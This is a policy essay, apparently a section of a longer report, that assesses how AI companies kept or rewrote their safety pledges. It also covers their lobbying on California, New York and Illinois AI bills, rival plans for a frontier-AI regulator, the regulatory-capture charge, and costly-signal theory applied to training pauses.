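| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D− |
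| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D− |

The index uses journalism as well as company documents, so its reviewers can sometimes compare a company's policy with what the company did. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. They could not check most of the companies' own claims, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

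The grades measure safety practices against the reviewers' own standards, not the share of its promises that a company kept. Neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai has published a framework. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, got an F for frameworks, while Z.ai, which did sign them, got a D−. The reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for its safety team. Some companies also gained a little credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

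Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies for releasing their models' weights, which lets customers add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair objection to some of the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral did not publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

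### Broken, late, rewritten and unverifiable promises

An average score treats very different failures alike. A company may have missed a deadline and still not done what it promised, or it may have done it late. It can also rewrite a promise before anyone can hold it to the old terms, or make one that outsiders don't have the information to check.

Mistral and Z.ai have broken their promises most clearly. Both agreed to publish a framework by February 2025, and neither had done so when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence 16 months later. Yet Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, later signed a letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A prohibition would be a much more drastic measure than publishing a framework, but signing the letter required less work from the company.

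**xAI's framework** was late. The draft it had ready for the Paris deadline covered only unspecified future models. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, by about 10 May 2025, but published it on 20 August, apparently without explaining the delay. By then it had already released Grok 4, a new flagship model. The index's reviewers found that the framework did not specify who decides what to do when a model reaches a danger threshold, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

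Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models within the scope of their agreement, which set no deadline. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. It said that the March version was experimental and that it publishes such documents when a model becomes generally available. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments.

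Google's explanation depends on what counts as a release. If a safety report is meant to let people judge a model before they rely on it, calling the model experimental doesn't help them, because they were already using it. But Google did not promise to publish the report first. Google's score of 86% for public reporting in the White House study does not reflect this episode, because the researchers stopped collecting evidence in December 2024.

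OpenAI's computing pledge included a specific figure but was still impossible to verify. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

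Altman restated the pledge that summer as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This could mean more or less than the original pledge. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and has 1,000 now, for example, the original pledge was for 20 units and the new one is for at least 200. But "safety efforts" could include routine work that OpenAI would have to do anyway, such as filtering harmful answers, whereas the original pledge was for research on a specific unsolved problem.

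Without figures on how OpenAI divides its computing power, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept either version of the commitment. The four-year period also doesn't end until July 2027. The team's closure is good evidence that OpenAI abandoned the original plan, but it doesn't prove that the company will miss its target.

**Anthropic's promise to pause** is the most important example of a rewritten promise. In September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements it had set for them. The promise had no deadline because it depended on what the models could do, and it applied regardless of what other companies did.

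In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic replaced binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not commit to following alone, according to the Future of Life Institute. It now promises to consider pausing rather than to pause, and its decision depends partly on what its competitors do. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world could become less safe.

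The explanation is coherent, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. If their conduct could justify dropping the promise, the promise was always conditional in practice, and employees or customers who took it as unconditional relied on something Anthropic was not prepared to deliver. In the company's favour, it changed the policy openly, and there is no public evidence that it had already broken the old one. The new version also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and the reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest grade for frameworks. Anthropic has also slowed down at least once since weakening the promise, when it delayed a training run nine months later.

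Other companies made similar changes. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another, Stuart Russell, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Russell's claim goes further than the evidence in the index, which shows that companies have given themselves more room to lower their standards but not that they have decided to lower them.

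All four companies had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their limits. That promise made no exception for competition. The companies could argue that the clause on changing their approach allows one, as long as they publish their reasons. If they are right, the commitments mainly require companies to explain their decisions rather than to stop.

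A company that promises to stop at a certain danger level can avoid breaking the promise by removing it first. A tracker that checks conduct only against the current version of the company's commitments will find no violation of that promise. Detecting the change requires keeping the old versions and comparing them with the new one.

### Whether those who warn most keep more

The table below compares each company's record on the White House and Seoul promises with how openly it discusses extreme risk. The descriptions draw on the Future of Life Institute's evidence from 2026 and, for some of the Chinese companies, on its late 2025 edition.

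| Company | How openly it discusses extreme risk | White House score | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the most consistent, with sharper warnings in 2026 | 80% | Published |
| OpenAI | Sometimes, though Altman has become more optimistic | 83% | Published |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders do so regularly, Google's do not | 77% (Google) | Published |
| Meta | Little before 2025, more since | 67% | Published |
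| xAI | Musk has often done so, the company has not | Did not sign | Published late |
| Z.ai | Some leaders do, the company rarely | Did not sign | Not published |
| DeepSeek | Some staff do, its leaders do not | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Plays it down | Did not sign | Not published |

Companies that warn more tend to have better records. The White House scores are a useful test of this because none of the 30 items rewards talk of extinction. Of the four companies that signed, Anthropic warns most openly, followed by OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their scores follow the same order, except that OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic. But a match at least this close would happen by chance about one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders either match the ranking exactly or differ from it by one swap of neighbours.

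The index covers more companies. A *rank correlation* measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 if they are opposite to 1 if they are identical:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings. Suppose the order from most to least open is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and Mistral. DeepSeek is then two places away from its rank by the index's overall grades, and Alibaba Cloud and xAI are each one place away. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36 ÷ 720 = 0.95, which is nearly perfect agreement.

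That ranking puts xAI near the bottom because the company itself says almost nothing about extreme risk. But a public warning can also come from a company's head, and Musk has warned about AI since at least 2014. Moving xAI to second place raises the sum of squared differences to 34 and lowers the correlation to 0.72. The exact figure deserves little weight, since a decision about one company can change it that much.

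The index also gives companies direct credit for what they say. Its ten indicators for information sharing include how openly a company's leaders discuss catastrophe, whether the company or its staff endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. If every indicator counted equally, raising one of these from an F to an A would add 0.4 points to the information sharing grade and less than 0.07 to the overall score. Leaving out information sharing and averaging the other five letter grades changes the order only slightly, with Alibaba Cloud moving ahead of Z.ai.

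The direct reward for talking is therefore too small to explain the pattern, but an indirect reward is harder to rule out. Reviewers who worry about extinction may trust a company whose chief executive shares their concern, and give it the benefit of the doubt on its research or governance.

Even if the grades are fair, they don't show that warning makes a company keep its promises. Leaders who worry about AI may both talk about the danger and spend more on preventing it. Larger companies can afford more safety staff, who write the documents that earn points. Chinese companies work under different laws and have made fewer voluntary promises, so much of the correlation may reflect the gap between the three leading American companies and the rest. A company that promises nothing also has no promises to break, so its record can look better than that of Anthropic, which made a promise to pause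 and later weakened it.

Following the same companies over time removes some of these differences and gives a less favourable picture. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which the Future of Life Institute describes as Anthropic's sharpest public warning up to then. The following month, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The institute concluded that the conviction of Anthropic's leaders and the company's commitments had "begun to move in opposite directions". In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if companies in several countries, including China, did so together under terms they could all verify, and neither offered to go first.

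Competition is a simpler explanation than the warnings for the retreat at all four companies, since Meta, which had warned far less, also weakened its pause commitments. But the warnings did not prevent the retreat. Leaders who had warned about extinction for years gave up or qualified the promises that would have been most expensive to keep, much as Meta did.

A better comparison would be between companies that warn to different degrees but have made the same promise with the same deadline. The White House accord comes close, because its six companies all have until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors. Hiring auditors is easy enough that all six may do it on time. The more informative differences will be in how independent the auditors are, how much access they get and whether the companies publish the auditors' findings.

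## What AI companies ask of lawmakers and what they lobby for

Companies that weakened their promises mostly blamed competition, which is also the usual argument for a law that binds all companies. Legislators in Europe and the United States have drafted several such laws since 2023. Each company's response to them shows how far it supports specific duties as well as regulation in general.

### Washington and Brussels in 2023

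On 16 May 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits, and rules that would not hold back small companies and researchers.

A week later Altman was in Europe, where the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The draft placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and legislators were deciding how to treat general-purpose models such as OpenAI's. Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

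In June 2023, *Time* magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, the company argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although it could be used in high-risk ways. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted that month did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

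OpenAI had therefore asked Europeans to regulate mainly how people use a model, and then asked Americans to license models based on what they can do. The two requests are compatible if GPT-3 was well below the level at which Altman thought a licence necessary. But they carried different risks for OpenAI, because the European law was close to passing and would apply to products the company was already selling, while the Senate had no licensing bill to vote on.

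### California's SB 1047

The first serious American test of AI companies' calls for regulation was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophes such as mass deaths.

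OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should handle national security risks and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta also opposed it, and Google objected to much of it. Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company xAI.

Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was amended, mainly to stop the state from penalising companies before any harm had occurred and to remove a planned new regulator. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September.

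The amendments weakened the bill, because a company that neglected its safety plan would have had less to fear until something went wrong. In the essay Anthropic released with its policy proposals in June 2026, Amodei wrote that he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He argued that a fixed list of requirements could easily leave a company spending 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter. Anthropic had seen this problem with its own voluntary policy, he wrote, and a voluntary policy is easier to correct than a law.

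### Light rules in 2025, then laws in three states

OpenAI had said in 2024 that the federal government should regulate AI. On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate again, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave. Axios reported that they pressed for minimal regulation and as much government support as possible against China. Asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman replied that "some policy is good, but it's easy for it to go too far". The senators' attitudes had also changed. Cruz, who chaired the hearing, called standards "a code word for regulation".

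That March, OpenAI had also asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws. House Republicans then proposed freezing such laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the freeze in the *New York Times*, and CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he wanted Congress to require transparency from AI companies instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

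That summer, the EU published a voluntary code to help developers comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The California senator behind SB 1047 later introduced SB 53, which left out the earlier bill's audits and special liability for catastrophes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, arguing that without it developers could face growing pressure to cut back their own disclosures to compete. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to count companies as complying with California's rules if they already followed the European code or had an agreement with federal agencies. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December, and both companies expressed support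 after the signing.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability when a model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The protection would have covered cases in which AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Developers would have qualified only if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

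Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of damage that the developer would have to pay for. The developer's expected liability is $5 million, so it has a financial reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk. SB 3444 would take away that reason for developers that were careless but not reckless, though only for the largest disasters. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis the approach was "pretty indefensible". OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

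Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and instead supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable for certain harms to children. Illinois eventually enacted a different bill, SB 315. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), its yearly audits go beyond the California and New York laws. Anthropic says it helped pass all three laws.

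### Three plans for a regulator

In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for overseeing frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that all three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and that each had borrowed from an existing regulator. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Altman chose the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Hassabis chose FINRA, a private body that Wall Street firms pay for and the government oversees.

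| | Amodei, June | Altman, 1 July | Hassabis, 14 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets or applies the tests | A government agency, or private evaluators that it authorises and inspects | A US-led international forum of governments and independent experts | A standards body paid for mostly by industry, working with federal agencies |
| When the rules bind | From the start | When countries and companies join | After a voluntary period, once the tests have proved reliable |
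| What happens to a dangerous model | The government blocks or reverses its release | Those who break the rules could lose access to the technology | It could not enter the US market, once tests became mandatory |
| Who is covered | Very large models from companies with high AI revenue or research spending | Countries and companies that take part | Any model that reaches set benchmark scores, whatever its country of origin |

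Amodei's plan would restrict a company soonest, because it needs only one government and no trial period. Altman's depends on an international agreement. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that companies start by voluntarily sharing their models up to 30 days before release. Of the three plans, only his gives the new body a possible role in coordinating a slowdown among developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he told reporters that he hoped the body would be running by the end of the year and that most of its board would be independent. The essay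 says only that the board would include independent experts. Because the industry would pay for the tests, this difference could decide who controls them.

Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang as more afraid of a few gatekeepers controlling AI than of its spread. Huang persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Google and OpenAI had thus called for both outside control of the most dangerous models and support for open ones within the same month. These positions are compatible only if somebody decides which models are too dangerous to release openly.

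### When Anthropic wrote a bill

Amodei's plan is the easiest to check, because Anthropic turned it into a draft bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals" in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The draft asked for less than the June essay in two important ways. The essay proposed that the government authorise and inspect evaluators. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's warning that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

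The June essay also called for the government to block any model that did not meet high safety standards. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would give no special weight to the evaluators' findings. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

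The word "imminent" would matter a great deal because a court might not apply it to a danger that most people would call serious. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a model has a 5% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon within two years.

The draft would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws that Anthropic had supported. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and the draft probably fails that test. Hashim thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would also override state laws on frontier AI. But he thought Anthropic's draft was better on security, models that escape control and AI that automates AI research.

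Anthropic had a reason to want a court involved. In June, the Trump administration had used an export order to freeze the company's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. In its framework, Anthropic had asked for protection against political favouritism and suggested that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. A right to go to court is a normal safeguard against arbitrary power, but it does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

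After days of criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei then asked, in his November essay, for government power to block training as well as releases. The revised bill will show whether Anthropic is prepared to put that request into legal language.

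The federal framework that OpenAI published in June has a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the framework described the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the organisations that would assess models. If Congress enacted only the finished parts, companies would be free of state rules before the federal ones worked.

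### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies that lobby the federal government must report what they spend. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million for the same years. Meta, which also lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million in 2025. The reports name bills and issues, but companies do not have to disclose which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. The reports also leave out lobbying in the states, where most binding AI laws have passed.

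Campaign spending is more revealing, because the groups that spend the money state their aims. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single light national framework instead of differing state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Federal election filings show that Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump.

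Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has set up its own groups to back state politicians friendly to the industry. Some organisations on both sides are nonprofits that do not have to name their donors, so the public record is incomplete.

Brockman's case is the hardest to reconcile with the public warnings because he co-wrote OpenAI's November appeal for shared limits. A donor can consistently support one strict federal law and oppose fifty different state laws, but the candidates Leading the Future helps elect would also vote on the federal law, and the group did not choose them for their willingness to restrict AI.

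### When opposition to a bill means something

The table compares what companies or their leaders asked for in general with their positions on particular measures. It leaves out voluntary agreements with the White House.

| Company | General request | Supported | Opposed or tried to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal licensing (2023), an international forum (2026) | The EU code, RAISE once signed, the Illinois liability shield | A high-risk label for general-purpose models in the EU, SB 1047, state regulation in general (2025) |
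| Anthropic | Federal power to block dangerous models (2026) | The EU code, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, SB 3261 | SB 1047 until amended, the ten-year freeze, the Illinois liability shield |
| Google | A standards body, voluntary at first (Hassabis, 2026) | The EU code | SB 1047 |
| Meta | Wide access to AI (2026) | None of these measures prominently | SB 1047, the EU code |
| xAI | A "referee" for AI (Musk, 2023) | SB 1047 (Musk), the safety chapter of the EU code | The rest of the EU code |

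A company that wants regulation can still oppose a bill because it regulates the wrong thing or might use up political support that a better bill would need. Such a company should be able to name the changes that would win its support, and should support the bill if legislators make them. Anthropic came close to doing this with SB 1047, though most of the changes it asked for made the bill easier to comply with.

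Opposing several bills is harder to excuse than opposing one. Suppose a company that sincerely wants regulation finds 40% of serious bills too flawed to support. If the bills were unrelated, the chance that it would oppose five in a row would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Real bills are related, which weakens this inference and also limits how much credit a company deserves for supporting several. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as largely modelled on the California and New York laws. Anthropic's support for all three is therefore closer to one decision than to three, apart from the audits.

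The reasons companies give lawmakers matter as well as the totals. If a company told a state that the matter was federal, told Congress that the rules should be light, and then asked Congress to override the states, that would suggest its calls for regulation were insincere. OpenAI did all of this between August 2024 and May 2025. It has since partly reversed its position. It told Munis that it had worked with legislators in California and New York on their safety laws and would keep working with states while there was no federal law. Meta has opposed regulation most consistently, but it also asked for regulation least, so its lobbying contradicts its public statements less.

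Anthropic has the best record of the five companies, but its support for regulation also weakens as the stakes rise. It firmly supported laws requiring disclosures that it mostly made already. But it sought to soften SB 1047's penalties, and its own draft made it difficult for the government to stop a model.

The timing limits what this evidence can prove. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September 2026. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* observed that companies can propose sweeping ideas that are unlikely to be adopted "and still claim they warned Washington".

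### The case for regulatory capture

Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on fixed costs. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he added that a company selling a single family of models can most easily absorb these costs, and that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Compliance costs can favor large AI companies. If testing, legal advice and audits cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $100 million. If each model needs its own $1 million evaluation, a company with one large model pays $1 million, while a company that builds 200 small ones for different customers pays $200 million. Larger companies also already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts.

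He also objects to where Anthropic would draw the line. Its framework applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 7 million hours

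and the training run costs about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much. As chips improve, the price will fall and more companies will cross the line, which is why Sacks wrote in October that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

Some people who support regulation share the worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

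The companies can reply that their plans exempt smaller firms. In his argument about computing power, Sacks overlooks a second condition in Anthropic's framework, which applies only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run would fall far below both figures. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier. He would also update the benchmarks that define the frontier, so that his rules would not spread to ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act also sets duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

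### Testing the charge on the Illinois law

SB 315 is a good test of both arguments because Anthropic supported it and it has the most expensive requirement of the three state laws. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law's heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, update it every year and pay for the annual audit, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, as large ones do.

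The law mostly doesn't cover custom models. In California's version, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A business that adapts someone else's model for its own customers would use only a tiny fraction of that amount. California's threshold is ten times the one Anthropic proposed.

Sacks's argument about fixed costs still applies among the large companies. If an audit costs $5 million, that is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion, while a developer just below the $500 million threshold pays nothing. The law therefore gives a growing company a small reason to stay below the threshold, and it costs the largest share of revenue for companies that have just passed it. It does not protect Anthropic, OpenAI or Google from start-ups and, if anything, gives the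 start-ups an advantage.

SB 53 could help Anthropic against its larger rivals. A company that already publishes a framework and works with outside evaluators has less to change than one that does neither. Anthropic presents this effect as a benefit when it argues that disclosure should be compulsory so that no company gains by dropping it. Any law that made careless companies behave like careful ones would have the same effect, so the effect is poor evidence of regulatory capture unless the required practices do nothing for safety.

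The text better supports a different complaint, that the law requires too little. Each company writes its own framework. California's law requires a developer that makes an important change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and forbids false statements about whether it is complying. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Such a rule would not have prevented this, since the company announced and explained the change. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that is 0.02% of revenue.

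The Illinois law also defines catastrophic risk more broadly than Anthropic's draft defines the grounds for blocking a model. Both set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a "foreseeable and material risk", while the draft requires a foreseeable and imminent one. The Illinois definition determines what companies must plan for and report, while the draft's determines when the government may block a model. But if Congress passed the draft, companies would no longer have to follow the Illinois rules, which would be replaced by a power the government could seldom use.

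Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models everywhere. A federal law that overrode them could therefore be a form of capture even if it exempted every start-up. Sacks and Hashim criticised the same draft, one because it would cover too many companies and the other because it would give the government too little power over them. Both could be right, and a law with both faults would suit large developers well, because they could afford the paperwork and would rarely have to fear an order to stop.

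Having no law would also suit some AI companies. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks wanted to leave safety to the developers and thought fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Leaving safety to developers would spare start-ups the fixed costs, but it would also let OpenAI, Google and Meta avoid audits. Some donors to Leading the Future would gain from this, so the suspicion that a policy serves the industry applies as much to opponents of regulation as to its supporters.

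## When a warning is credible

While Congress was still debating what to require of AI companies, two of them began to restrict themselves. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training twice and dropped a model it had planned to release. Anthropic let in outside evaluators and delayed a training run. These acts may be better evidence of what the companies believe than essays or testimony, because the companies gave something up. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a company that did not believe its own warnings would have done the same.

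### What a delay can show

The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of costly signals in 1973 to explain why employers value a degree. If studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will finish. A degree is then evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

The same logic applies to AI companies. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a company, in recruits, customers and goodwill in Congress, and that delaying a model costs 15 in lost sales. A sincere company also values the added safety at 9, so it comes out 4 ahead if it delays. An insincere company places no value on the safety and would end up 5 behind. Only the sincere company delays, so outsiders can tell the two apart.

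If a statement costs nothing, both companies would gain 10 from being believed, so both make it. The audience hears the same words from each and learns nothing. (A costless good deed is also the kind that does least to keep people behaving well, if Gneezy and colleagues are right about sacrifice.)

A delay separates the two companies only when

cost to a sincere company < value of being believed < cost to an insincere one

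The second condition fails if being believed becomes worth 20, because the insincere company then gains 5 by delaying. Being believed could become worth that much when companies fear a harsh law. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms someone else sets. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

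The first condition can fail too. A sincere company might think that a particular delay would do little for safety and value it at only 2. It would then be 13 worse off if it delayed, so it would carry on. A company that doesn't delay may therefore still be sincere.

Real signals rarely separate companies perfectly. Suppose outsiders start by giving a company a 50% chance of being sincere, and think that 90% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would delay. After seeing a delay, they should raise their estimate to

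(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If 80% of insincere companies would also have delayed, the estimate rises only to 53%.

### Why warnings are not quite free

Public warnings do put developers at some risk. They can help bring about a law, give plaintiffs evidence of what a company knew, and invite charges of hypocrisy. By 13 September, according to Berkowitz, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session and act on AI.

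A cost makes a warning informative only if it deters insincere companies more than sincere ones. If a law would cost a company 100, and a warning makes that law 3 percentage points more likely, the company expects to lose 3 by giving the warning. An insincere company that gains 10 from being believed would still give it.

Detailed admissions distinguish careful companies from careless ones better than general warnings do. Suppose a company considers publishing all its internal safety tests. A careful company has few failures to reveal and loses little. A careless one would reveal failures that lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so it keeps the tests private. A published test result can therefore be better evidence of sincerity than a speech about extinction, even though the speech sounds more alarming.

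### What the companies gave up in 2026

The table compares the main voluntary acts of 2026 on four questions. A finished pause is firmer evidence than a promised one, because a company can end a policy at any time but can't get back the weeks it has already lost.

| Act | What the company gave up | Who can check | Can the company undo it? | How it also served the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of training on its next models, and longer for its largest run | Mainly its own staff | Yes, and it restarted the large run on 28 August | Made another break-in less likely |
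| OpenAI's September pause | About four weeks of its most advanced training | Mainly its own staff | Yes, and it resumed by 23 October | The same, while lawmakers were pressing for action |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of an improved model for perhaps a month | Anyone can see that the model did not come out, but not the full test results | Yes, by releasing a corrected version | Kept an unreliable product away from customers |
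| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Staff time and some control over bad news | The evaluators | Yes, by ending their access | Reassured customers and recruits |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks on its next model | Staff, and evaluators if they have access | It could start early, but has already lost several weeks | Improved its reputation and protected its models from theft |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks of each new model's help with research | Staff, and evaluators if they have access | Yes, because it is an experiment | Gave it practice with a rule it wants for everyone |

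### OpenAI's two pauses

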